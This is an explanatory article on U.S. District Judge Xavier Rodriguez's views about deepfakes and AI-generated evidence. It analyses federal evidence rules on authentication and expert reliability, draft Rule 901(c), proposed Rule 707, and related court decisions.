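# Judge Xavier Rodriguez on deepfakes, authentication and AI-generated evidence

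## Who Judge Rodriguez is and which evidence rules are in dispute

Xavier Rodriguez is a United States district judge in San Antonio, Texas, who writes and speaks about artificial intelligence in the courts. Part of that work concerns deepfakes, which are audio, video, images or documents made or altered with AI to pass for genuine records. American courts already have rules for keeping forgeries and unreliable science from juries, but most of them predate the technology. Judges, scholars and practising lawyers disagree about whether those rules are still adequate, and Rodriguez is one of the few sitting trial judges to have taken part in this debate publicly.

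Rodriguez came to the subject through employment law and electronic records. According to the biography published by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *U.S. District Judge Xavier Rodriguez*, he was a litigation and employment partner at Fulbright & Jaworski and sat on the Texas Supreme Court from September 2001 to November 2002. President George W. Bush appointed him to the federal trial court, where he has served since August 2003. He sits on advisory boards at two organisations that work on e-discovery, the exchange of emails, files and other electronic records before trial. He joined the board at the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, in 2018 and the one at EDRM (the Electronic Discovery Reference Model) in 2020. He has taught at St. Mary's University School of Law in San Antonio since 2009, and he edited the handbook *Essentials of E-Discovery*. This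 background matters because much of the work of proving a file genuine happens in discovery, when one side can ask what device made a recording and where that device is now.

The biography also lists a seat on the federal judiciary's Committee on Judicial Resources, but not on the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence. He therefore appears to comment on that committee's work as a nonmember.

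Judge Rodriguez is not wary of AI in general. He told the Washington Post that he feeds court filings into an AI tool to get a chronology before a hearing, and that he sometimes has AI draft a ruling once he has decided the case (Wu, 2026, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*). Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) names him as a co-founder of the Judicial AI Consortium, which Magistrate Judge Maritza Braswell set up to fill gaps in judges' training.

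### His record on AI evidence

St. Mary's University School of Law says on its page *The Hon. Xavier Rodriguez* that he has given more than 450 presentations. Only a few of his known works and talks relate to AI evidence, and some are much stronger evidence of his views than others.

The earliest item on AI is a review of *When Machines Can Be Judge, Jury, and Executioner*, a book by Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge in New York. The legal news service Law360 published the review on 19 May 2021. The book is largely about AI tools that help officials decide whom to detain and how long to imprison them, so the review shows little more than an early interest in AI.

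Rodriguez's main work is *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Practice of Law* (2023), which appeared in the Sedona Conference's journal. It surveys the subject for practising lawyers, with sections on topics such as confidentiality, billing and hiring software, and devotes about six pages to evidence. Rodriguez built those pages largely out of quotations. The warning that deepfakes may make jurors distrust genuine video is a passage from the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn. The call for judges to act as strict gatekeepers comes from an article by Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, Paul Grimm, a former federal judge in Maryland, and two colleagues. Rodriguez's own comments are shorter and more tentative. He wrote that the existing rules "may be flexible enough and sufficient" for challenges to AI-created evidence, but only in a subordinate clause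 of a sentence recommending that courts set adequate deadlines for hearings on reliability. He knew Grossman and Grimm's work well and had relied on it, and Grossman was among the people he thanked for comments or source material. He later criticised one of the pair's proposals.

A version for Texas lawyers came out in the South Texas Law Review in fall 2023, and San Antonio Lawyer reprinted it in three parts in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence and the Practice of Law in Texas*. Because it adapts the same work, it should not count as an independent statement of his views.

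There is little record of his views from the next two years. He discussed rules of procedure and evidence with Judge Braswell on a podcast, Thomson Reuters Institute's *Courting Change* (2025). In December 2025 the American Bar Association's Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence issued its second and last report, with a substantial part on the courts. According to a summary of that part by LawNext, a legal technology news site, judges increasingly face questions about how to authenticate evidence, how to respond when a party calls legitimate evidence fake, and whether the present rules are adequate. The summary does not mention Rodriguez, and even if he helped with the drafting, a task force's joint text is poor evidence of what any one contributor thinks.

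His most pointed remarks date from early 2026 and are recorded in other people's accounts. Doug Austin, who edits the site eDiscovery Today, announced a webinar for 22 January in *How to Detect and Challenge Deepfake Evidence in the AI Era* (2026). EDRM hosted it, and Nextpoint, which sells software for managing evidence, sponsored it. Rodriguez appeared with Austin, the cybersecurity specialist Felix Hernandez and a moderator from Nextpoint's consulting arm. The fullest account is Nextpoint's own, *A Federal Judge and Legal Experts Reveal How to Detect and Challenge* (2026), posted on 3 March. It quotes several of Rodriguez's remarks and paraphrases the rest, between passages promoting the company's product. It also calls Paul Grimm "Andrew" and garbles the surname of Victoria Kolakowski, a California judge who had dealt with a deepfake. The quotations are probably close to what Rodriguez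 said, but the paraphrases of technical legal points are less reliable.

On 26 March he spoke at Techshow, the American Bar Association's legal technology conference in Chicago, in a session called "Deepfakes in Court". He presented with Stephen Embry, a former defence lawyer who publishes a blog on legal technology. The ABA Journal's report on the session, *Deepfakes mean 'everyone will have to expert up'* (2026), quotes Rodriguez on employment cases and on the cost of experts. It attributes other points to the two men jointly, so those points cannot safely be attributed to Rodriguez alone.

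Since then he has mostly written and spoken about related subjects. With Northwestern University researchers, he published a survey of federal judges about their own use of AI tools. The survey, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), received 112 replies from a sample of 502. At the end of March he sat on a panel about discovery in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, listed in the programme of ASU Law's *ASU-Arkfeld eDiscovery, Law and Technology Conference*. In a recent special issue of the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, he wrote about who controls the data on employees' personal phones rather than deepfakes. Another judge, William Matthewman, proposed ten rule changes in the same issue, as ACEDS's *A Judge Just Called for 10 New Rules on AI Evidence* reports.

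Web and news searches under Judge Rodriguez's name turned up no ruling by him on an alleged deepfake. A search of court dockets might find one, and trial judges decide many evidence objections aloud, without a written opinion. As far as is publicly known, though, he has given his views off the bench and has not had to apply them to a disputed recording in a contested case.

### The rules as they stand

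At Techshow, Rodriguez called employment cases "real ripe" for deepfakes. Suppose, for example, that a worker sues for race discrimination and offers a voicemail in which a manager seems to use a slur. The worker, as the party offering the evidence, is the proponent, and the employer, who says the voicemail is fake, is the opponent.

Evidence must first be relevant, which under Rule 401 means that it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Rule 402 makes relevant evidence admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it. The voicemail is clearly relevant if the manager really left it.

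That proviso is the business of Rule 901, on authentication: showing that an item is what its proponent says it is. Rule 901(a) requires only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" to that effect. Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor who serves as the Advisory Committee's reporter, its academic adviser and draftsman, calls this a mild standard in *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Rule 901(b) gives examples of proof that will do, and a proponent may use one or combine several:

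- Under 901(b)(1), a witness with personal knowledge can testify that the item is what it purports to be.
- Under 901(b)(4), the proponent can point to contents, internal patterns or other distinctive features, taken together with the circumstances.
- Under 901(b)(5), someone who has heard a person's voice before can identify it on a recording.

Testimony from a colleague who has worked with the manager for years and recognises her voice is therefore enough for the worker to get the voicemail admitted. But the colleague could honestly give the same testimony about a good clone of her voice.

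Rule 104 determines who decides whether the voicemail is genuine by dividing preliminary questions between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most questions of admissibility, such as whether a witness is qualified or a conversation is privileged. The judge decides these on the balance of probabilities and may consider material the jury could not hear. Rule 104(b) covers evidence whose relevance depends on another fact, and authenticity is the standard example. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that fact from the admissible evidence it will have, and the jury then decides whether the fact is true.

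The difference between the two standards can decide a case. A judge might think there is a 40 per cent chance that the voicemail is genuine. Under Rule 104(b), she would still let the jury hear it if a reasonable jury could find it genuine. If authenticity fell under Rule 104(a), she would exclude it. Some current reform proposals would move authenticity to Rule 104(a).

According to Capra, the threshold is so low because a jury that finds an item inauthentic drops it from the case, "so no real damage is done". This was a reasonable assumption about forged letters, but it depends on jurors being able to spot the forgery. Capra himself says the danger of deepfakes is that a jury will believe a fake because fakes are hard to uncover.

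An opponent who loses on authentication can still object under Rule 403. The rule lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues or misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. The word "substantially" means the test favors admission. In the 2023 article, Rodriguez wrote that lawyers offering AI evidence should expect challenges under two rules, 901(a) and 403.

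Expert testimony must meet a stricter test. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to screen scientific testimony for reliability. It suggested they consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among specialists. Rule 702 now requires that an expert's testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 clarified that the party offering the testimony must show the judge that it more likely than not meets each requirement. Before then, some courts had been leaving weaknesses in an expert's basis or method for the jury to weigh.

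Rule 901 sets a lower bar for admitting a suspected fake than Rule 702 sets for admitting expert testimony that it is fake. Under Rule 901, the worker needs only the colleague's word to get the voicemail before the jury. If the employer hires an audio analyst to testify that the voicemail is a clone, Rule 702 requires the employer to first persuade the judge that the analyst's method is more likely than not reliable.

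In his 2023 article, Rodriguez closed his discussion of deepfakes with Grossman and Grimm's statement that the Rule 702 amendment heightens the judge's duty under Rule 104(a) to admit only technical evidence that is "sufficiently authentic, valid, reliable". That is sound for the analyst's testimony, but the authenticity of the voicemail itself falls under Rule 104(b), where the judge's role is much smaller. The article does not make this distinction clear.

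### Acknowledged and unacknowledged AI evidence

The term "AI evidence" covers two different disputes. Acknowledged AI evidence is material that all sides know AI produced, such as a program's estimate of a car's speed from dashcam footage. The parties argue about whether the program is accurate, what data it was trained on and whether it suits this use, which are questions of reliability much like those under Rule 702. Unacknowledged AI evidence is material that one party offers as genuine and the other calls an AI fake, like the voicemail. The parties argue about whether it is authentic, and a finding that some program works well does not settle whether the manager spoke those words.

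One exhibit can raise both problems. For example, a party might offer a recording from which software has removed background noise, and the opponent might doubt both the original recording and the noise removal.

The evidence pages of the 2023 article do not use this pair of terms, and they discuss the reliability of AI systems and deepfakes under a single heading. By the January 2026 webinar, according to Nextpoint, Rodriguez was treating the two kinds of evidence separately and describing different reform proposals for each. The terms also matter for reading the official drafts, because Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability test to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, while draft Rule 901(c) deals with alleged deepfakes. The ABA Journal reports that Rodriguez cited Proposed Rule 707 as possible guidance in a session about deepfakes, although a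 test of a machine's reliability does little to catch a forgery that a party presents as an ordinary recording.

### How a federal evidence rule changes

The Advisory Committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman of New York, drafts an amendment and sends it to the judiciary's Standing Committee on rules. If the Standing Committee agrees, it publishes the draft for public comment, usually for about six months. The Advisory Committee then revises or drops the draft. If the Advisory Committee keeps it, the draft goes back to the Standing Committee, then to the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, and then to the Supreme Court. The Court sends the rules it adopts to Congress by 1 May, and they take effect on 1 December of that year unless Congress intervenes.

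Capra estimates that making a new rule takes at least three years. In 2014 the committee considered special authentication rules for emails, texts and social media posts, but it gave up the project, partly because Rule 901 already seemed flexible enough and partly because a rule about particular technologies might be obsolete by the time it took effect. Capra called this "the MySpace problem", and in hindsight he thinks the committee was right, because courts went on to apply Rule 901 to digital messages without great difficulty. Deepfakes are a harder test of the same policy because the methods for making them can change several times in the three years a rule needs. Proposed Rule 707 went out for public comment in August 2025. The committee has discussed draft Rule 901(c) but has not published it for comment.

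## Deepfakes, false claims of fakery and the burden of proof

Judge Rodriguez regards faked evidence as an old problem. He opened the January 2026 webinar with Stalin's retouched photographs and nineteenth-century portraits with swapped heads. According to Nextpoint, he then said that "the difference now is accessibility." Forgery used to take skill, but anyone with a phone can now clone a voice. Felix Hernandez, the cybersecurity specialist on the panel, made the same point by appearing on camera as George Clooney and then switching live to Eddie Murphy.

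Paul Grimm, the former federal judge whose work Rodriguez often quotes, agrees that there has always been fake evidence, but he said in 2024 that there was "never fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly". He told Law360 for its article *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that some change to the rules is necessary, whereas Rodriguez has not publicly gone beyond his tentative 2023 remark that the present rules may be flexible enough.

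Rodriguez expects deepfakes to cause trouble first in family and employment cases. The ABA Journal reports that he and Stephen Embry, his co-presenter at Techshow, both pointed to family law, where Embry imagined a husband in a domestic assault case producing a fake tape of his wife threatening him. Rodriguez added employment law, and he thinks the fake could come from either side: a worker could fake a manager's racist remark, or a manager could fake a worker's remark to justify firing her. Doug Austin told the webinar about a similar incident outside court, in which an athletic director at a Baltimore-area high school used AI to fake racist remarks in his principal's voice and circulated the recording online. The principal needed police protection at home, and the athletic director received four months in jail.

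Deepfakes also make it easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend. Rodriguez took this point from a 2020 article by Riana Pfefferkorn, quoting a passage in which the opponent of an authentic video calls it a deepfake to keep it out of evidence or make jurors doubt it. Pfefferkorn expects that jurors may eventually want technical proof that any video is genuine, a "reverse CSI effect". Rodriguez did not propose a remedy. A rule that makes fakes easier to challenge also makes genuine recordings easier to challenge, and much of the disagreement over burdens of proof depends on whether people worry more about accepting fakes or rejecting genuine recordings.

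### What Rodriguez expects from discovery

Rodriguez relies more on pretrial discovery and questioning than on the evidence rules. Lawyers fear that a deepfake will first appear in front of a jury, he said at the webinar, but "that's probably not how it's going to happen", because there will be discovery and people will ask questions. In the example of the voicemail with the slur, the employer can ask for the original file, the phone that received it and the phone company's record of the call. If the worker has only a copy of a copy and no longer has the phone, the employer has reason to be suspicious regardless of how the voicemail sounds.

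On a second Techshow panel, with former Texas state judge Roy Ferguson, Rodriguez said he wants lawyers to put similar questions to their own clients (ABA Journal, *Judges encourage lawyers to ask more questions about their electronic evidence*, 2026). He expects a competent lawyer to find out whose device it was, whether it was for work or private use, and who else had access to it, but not to conduct a forensic investigation. His rule of thumb is to ask whether the evidence is too good to be true. He said Arizona was considering an ethics rule that would require a lawyer with such evidence to inquire further before giving it to the other side or the court. Ferguson took the stricter view that a lawyer who submits doubtful evidence and leaves the judge to sort it out breaks the duty of candour in many states.

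Both judges also urged lawyers to talk to their opponents early. "Everybody just wants to rush to the fight without the talk in advance," Rodriguez complained. He has said less about warning the judge. His closest advice is a 2023 recommendation that scheduling orders leave enough time for a hearing on reliability, which helps only if someone has raised the problem by then.

Discovery is a good answer for federal employment cases with lawyers on both sides, the kind Rodriguez hears, but a weaker one for family cases in state courts, where many people have no lawyer and hearings can come quickly. Criminal cases present other difficulties. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal prosecution in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to produce an indictment. The government later dropped the case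 without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and the public record does not show who found the fabrication or how.

At the webinar, Rodriguez described a case in which sophisticated parties have spent money on a deepfake and each side has an expert. "I'm not sure what a judge is going to do with that," he said. At Techshow he predicted "yet another discovery war" that would be messy and probably expensive.

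### The voicemail under Rule 901 and draft Rule 901(c)

Suppose that after discovery the worker still says the voicemail is real and the manager still denies leaving it. Under the current Rule 901, testimony from a colleague who recognises the manager's voice is enough to get the recording to the jury, and the employer must then persuade the jurors that it is fake.

Draft Rule 901(c) would add two steps, which Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out in full. The employer, as opponent, would first have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that someone fabricated the voicemail, in whole or in part, with generative AI. If the employer did so, the worker would have to show the judge that the voicemail is more likely than not authentic. (One sentence of the report assigns this second burden to the opponent, but the text of the rule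 puts it on the proponent.)

Calling the voicemail a deepfake would not be enough to satisfy the first step. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, has proposed a list of facts that could. As Brinsa summarises it, the list includes odd or missing metadata, mismatched timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the file, and the proponent's known use of generative AI tools. By Brinsa's count, a person could see or hear at most two of the eight items in the recording itself. The others concern the file's history or outside evidence, and Rodriguez expects lawyers to uncover much of that in discovery. His approach and the draft rule are therefore more compatible than his comments on reform might suggest.

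The draft does not make clear whether the manager's sworn denial would be enough. She knows whether she left the message, and a reasonable juror could believe her. If her word is enough, almost every employer will clear the first step, because almost every manager in her position will deny it. If it is not, an employer facing a convincing fake may need an expert to get a hearing. The draft also covers only generative AI, so it would not help an employer who can show that someone cut and rearranged real speech with ordinary editing software. The committee has asked for advice on whether to extend the draft to all AI, but that would not cover such edits either.

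The second step would make it harder for the worker to get the voicemail admitted. The committee says in its draft note that a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because they may honestly believe that a deepfake is genuine. The colleague's testimony would therefore probably not be enough, and the worker would need the phone, the original file or a record of the call. A judge who thought the voicemail only 40 per cent likely to be genuine would have to exclude it. If the judge put the likelihood at 60 per cent, the jury would hear the voicemail, and the employer could still argue that it was fake.

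### The Grimm and Grossman proposal

Grossman and Grimm (2025) say in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* that even computer scientists find it nearly impossible to tell authentic content from fake. Their version of Rule 901(c) would also have two steps, with the judge deciding both. The original wording required the opponent to show that the item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. Under the revised wording, the opponent need only show that a jury could reasonably find that someone had used AI to fabricate or alter it. The proponent must then show that the item's value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the opponent. The Advisory Committee considered Grossman and Grimm's ideas at its meeting on 8 November 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025).

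The revision fixed a problem. Under the original wording, an employer who passed the first step had already shown that the voicemail was probably fake, which left very little evidentiary value to weigh.

Under the revised test, the employer's first step is much the same as under the committee's draft. At the second step, the judge weighs how much the voicemail would prove, allowing for her doubts about it, against the harm if jurors believe a slur the manager never uttered. Unlike under the draft, she does not have to decide whether the voicemail is genuine. Two judges who both put the chance that it is genuine at 40 per cent could rule differently. One might think that no juror could put a recorded slur out of mind, while the other might give more weight to the worker's lack of other direct evidence.

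This flexibility is the best argument for the proposal. If nobody can reliably tell real recordings from fakes, a rule that requires the judge to find authenticity will sometimes shut out genuine recordings whose owners kept poor records. A balancing test lets the judge admit them when the risk is tolerable, but it also makes rulings harder to predict. The committee rejected a different proposal, from two professors, partly for that reason. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025), that proposal would have let judges exclude an item even after a witness with personal knowledge had vouched for it, and the committee thought that discretion without a standard could produce inconsistent results.

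Rodriguez's best-known objection may be aimed at this test. "That would seem to be flipping the burden," Nextpoint quotes him as saying. "We've never done that in the law before." Nextpoint presents this as a response to a separate proposal by Grossman and Grimm for acknowledged AI evidence, which would require the proponent to show that an AI system is valid, reliable and unbiased. The objection makes little sense there, because the proponent already bears the burden of showing reliability under Rule 702. It fits the deepfake test much better, since Rule 403 favours admission, whereas Grossman and Grimm would exclude a suspect item unless the proponent showed that its value outweighed the prejudice. Nextpoint's writer gets names wrong elsewhere in the article and may have attached the remark to the wrong proposal.

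On either reading, "never" is too strong. Rule 609 already bars prosecutors from using some past convictions against a defendant who testifies unless their value as proof outweighs the prejudice to him. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee voted 7–2 to recommend making that test stricter.

### Judge or jury

Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, would have judges rather than jurors decide whether audio and video recordings are authentic. The party offering a recording would have to prove its authenticity to the judge, presumably on the balance of probabilities, as under Rule 104(a). A judge who found the recording authentic would instruct the jury to accept that finding.

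Under the proposal, jurors would not hear a recording that the judge thought was probably fake. If the judge found a recording genuine, lawyers could not keep hinting that it was a deepfake. The draft rule gives a party with a genuine recording less protection, because the other side can challenge it again in front of the jury.

Rodriguez doubts that judges can tell whether someone has altered an image any better than jurors can. "I'm not any smarter than the 12 people in the jury," he said at the webinar. At Techshow he and Embry listed the choice between judge and jury among the questions still unanswered. Rodriguez is probably right that judges are no better at spotting alterations by eye, but Delfino's case does not depend on that. A judge can spend a day on a file's history while the jury is out of the room, consider material that jurors may not hear, and give reasons that an appeals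 court can review. The greater weakness of her proposal is the binding instruction. A judge who was 55 per cent sure that the voicemail was genuine would have to tell jurors to treat the matter as settled, and they could not correct the judge's mistake if it was not.

Nextpoint's account of the webinar lists three reform ideas for unacknowledged AI evidence: requiring more than a witness's word, letting judges decide authenticity, and making the challenger produce evidence of fabrication. Draft Rule 901(c) combines all three. Rodriguez expressed concern about how much evidence and how many experts such reforms would require, but he does not appear to have said whether he supports the draft.

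Judge William Matthewman's ten proposed rule changes include pretrial notice and a new authentication standard. Of these changes, notice would help Rodriguez's approach most. If the employer can save its objection for trial, the worker has no time to find the old phone or hire anyone to examine it, and discovery cannot help in the way he expects. The Advisory Committee has also moved toward requiring notice. Its December 2025 draft left the matter to each judge, but the May 2026 version would require a party alleging fabrication to give reasonable notice before trial unless the court orders otherwise. The court could therefore make an exception for an opponent who discovers the problem late.

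### Why the Advisory Committee is waiting

The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes draft Rule 901(c) as "prepared, but not approved". The plan is to keep the text ready in case courts need it. According to Furman's May 2026 report, the main reason for waiting is that there are few examples of courts having to deal with a possible deepfake, despite all the commentary.

The best evidence for this is a survey that the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, sent to federal judges in January 2026. According to Brinsa, 931 judges replied, or 45 per cent. Only 15 of them, fewer than 2 per cent, said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of the 15 had seen it happen once. The survey supports the view that federal judges are not yet struggling with such disputes. It is much weaker evidence of how many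 fakes there are, because judges could report only the challenges that litigants made. It also excluded state courts, which handle nearly all family cases. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

The committee also has reason to fear making a rule too early. Its draft would give every litigant a new way to contest a genuine recording, and the technology could change before the rule took effect. But keeping a draft in reserve saves less time than the committee implies when it says the rule would be "ready to go without delay". The Standing Committee approved the Rule 609 amendment for publication in June 2025, and on the normal timetable it cannot take effect before December 2027. If deepfakes suddenly became common in court, draft Rule 901(c) would probably take more than two years to come into effect.

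The committee returned to the subject in Boston on 15 October 2026 with a panel that included staff from OpenAI and Meta. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Even so, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules.

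### How courts have ruled

Courts have had some success against unsupported claims of fakery, and the committee cites two federal cases to argue that judges can already control the liar's dividend. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message. The defence had not connected the demonstration to any message in the case, so it could only have made jurors doubt text messages in general. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and a federal judge in New York overturned the judgment the defence had won.

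An Ontario court reached a similar result in *R. v. Medow* (2025). *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage because nothing supported them. These rulings support Rodriguez's view that existing rules are adequate. They are less helpful when the party alleging a deepfake has some evidence, such as a missing original file, but the recording is genuine.

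In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), the plaintiffs submitted deepfake videos to the California Superior Court. The videos had robotic movements, sound that did not match the picture, and colour photographs laid over black-and-white backgrounds. Judge Victoria Kolakowski investigated the videos herself, described their flaws in her order and ended the plaintiffs' case as a sanction. She also uploaded the videos to Google Drive so that they would remain available for review. The sanction required no new evidence rule, and it punished the plaintiffs for submitting fakes, whereas a ruling on authentication would only have excluded the videos. But she could see the flaws in these videos, and Austin told the webinar that the deepfakes "weren't very good" and that he expects much better ones in future cases.

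## Machine-generated evidence, expert testimony and proposed Rule 707

When a party openly offers a computer program's conclusions as evidence, the dispute is about whether the program got the answer right, rather than whether the evidence was forged. In 2023 Judge Rodriguez treated such output much like an expert's opinion, which a judge would screen under Rule 702 and *Daubert*. The early deadlines he recommended for reliability hearings matter here because an opponent who first sees the output a week before trial has no time to test the program or find someone who understands it.

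Rodriguez raised the possibility that the proponent would have to disclose the program's training data. A machine-learning program finds patterns in examples, so if the examples are unsuitable, it can make errors that its output does not reveal. Rodriguez also noted that some experts worry about "data inbreeding", in which AI tools learn from material that other AI tools produced. But the training data may include private records and may be far too large for an opposing expert to read. Testing the program on cases with known answers will often reveal more than disclosure would.

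He also saw that a program's output can be hard to explain. An accountant can walk a jury through a spreadsheet formula, but a large neural network computes its result from a huge set of numerical weights, none of which can be read as a reason. The Advisory Committee has since addressed this problem in the note to its latest draft of Rule 707. Furman reports that, under the note, if nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown it to be reliable. The proponent can still succeed by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. This seems the right compromise, since a well-tested program that nobody can fully explain may be more dependable than an untested one that is easy to explain.

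Rodriguez's warning about updates has received less attention. A developer might validate a program in January and change it in March, and any evidence produced after the change would come from a version the January study did not test. Under the committee's note, judges would ask what records a system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce its output, but the note does not call for checking that the party used the tested version.

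### Two decisions on secret algorithms

A developer that treats its program as a trade secret can obstruct all of these inquiries. Rodriguez contrasted two court decisions on secret algorithms and preferred the second.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing, among other things, his risk scores from a program called COMPAS. The developer would not reveal how the program weighed its inputs, and Loomis argued that this denied him due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the program and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court required written warnings about the scores and barred judges from using them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

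*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned software that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. The district used the estimates in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The vendor kept its methods secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the estimates. A federal magistrate judge allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check the estimates for errors. In his view, if the secrecy was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy, not to make the vendor disclose its methods.

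The contrast is weaker than it appears, because neither court was deciding what a jury could hear. *Loomis* concerned sentencing, where the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply, and the Houston case was about how a public employer may treat its staff. Both claims rested on constitutional limits on government, which give little help to a company facing evidence from a rival's software in a contract dispute. *Loomis* also carries more weight because it is a final ruling by a state's highest court, while the Houston judge only declined to end a claim before trial, and the parties later settled.

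Rodriguez's preference is still sound, and it does not need constitutional support because Rule 702 already requires the proponent to show reliability. If a vendor's secrecy makes that impossible, the judge can exclude the output and let the vendor keep its secret, which is close to the Houston remedy. A party that merely licensed the software may lose useful evidence this way, but unlike its opponent, it chose the software.

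### The gap in Rule 702

Rule 702 governs witness testimony, so a judge can use it to examine an expert's reliance on AI in reaching an opinion, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. Furman writes that a party can do this by submitting a written certificate under Rule 902(13), which authenticates computer output without a live witness, or by calling someone who "pressed the button" on a program, such as facial recognition software, but has no idea how it works. The rule against hearsay is unlikely to help, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

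Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the product of a system by showing that the system "produces an accurate result". This showing is subject to the same low threshold as other authentication. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, considers the complaint that the provision confuses authenticity with reliability. It examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 to assess what effect the provision has and what would follow from abolishing it. Capra, the committee's reporter, cautioned in October 2025 that abolition could disturb the authentication of "simple machine-generated evidence". The committee's current draft would keep the provision. A party that met the stricter reliability test would automatically satisfy 901(b)(9), but satisfying 901(b)(9) would not be enough to get the evidence admitted.

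Proposed Rule 707, as first published, would have applied Rule 702's four reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony when given by a person. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". The committee chose a separate rule because it had just amended Rule 702, in 2023, and did not want to add a section about machines to a rule that covers every kind of expert.

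Rodriguez's 2023 approach leads to much the same result as this proposal, but that does not make him a supporter of it. According to the ABA Journal's paraphrase, he referred to the proposal at Techshow as possible guidance during a discussion of whether lawyers must question evidence that their own clients produce, a duty the rule does not address. The reported remark includes no opinion on whether the judiciary should adopt the rule.

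### The comments and the redraft

The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate, Bankruptcy, Civil, and Criminal* (2025) opened the rule to public comment from August 2025 until 16 February 2026. Five witnesses testified at the first hearing, on 15 January. Lawyers there were sceptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026). The committee held a second hearing on 29 January. In its May agenda book, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 received by the deadline, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

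On 7 May the committee decided not to advance the rule. It agreed unanimously to take a revised version to a conference of technical experts and litigators in the autumn. Capra had drafted three versions, which differed mainly on the role of experts:

- One would require an expert to establish reliability before the judge could admit the output.
- Another would ordinarily require an expert but allow other proof, such as convincing validation studies, in exceptional circumstances.
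- The strictest would require an expert both for admission and at trial, where the other side could cross-examine.

Members preferred the middle version. It also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires the proponent to give reasonable notice. It does not apply to facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

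Most commenters had objected to the word "machine". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free-market causes, used dictionary definitions to show how broad the word could be. The redraft partly meets this complaint. Furman explained that the new wording would exclude faxes, emails and simple copies of a phone's contents. But the redraft borrows a statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by humans. Read literally, that definition might include a fairly ordinary forecasting program. The Justice Department pointed out that its own definition differs and that many tools in common use combine AI with other technology.

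In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation praised the proposal's goals but also argued that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A party that reads a rule for AI evidence "without an expert" may well see a chance to save the expert's fee. This objection to the published text was reasonable, but it has much less force against the redraft, under which a party would ordinarily need an expert to get the output admitted.

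Even so, a proponent could use an expert to satisfy the judge and then present the output to the jury without one. The committee suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The opponent could also call its own expert or show that the program had given inconsistent answers. None of these fully replaces questioning someone who can defend the result, so the strictest version is better on this point.

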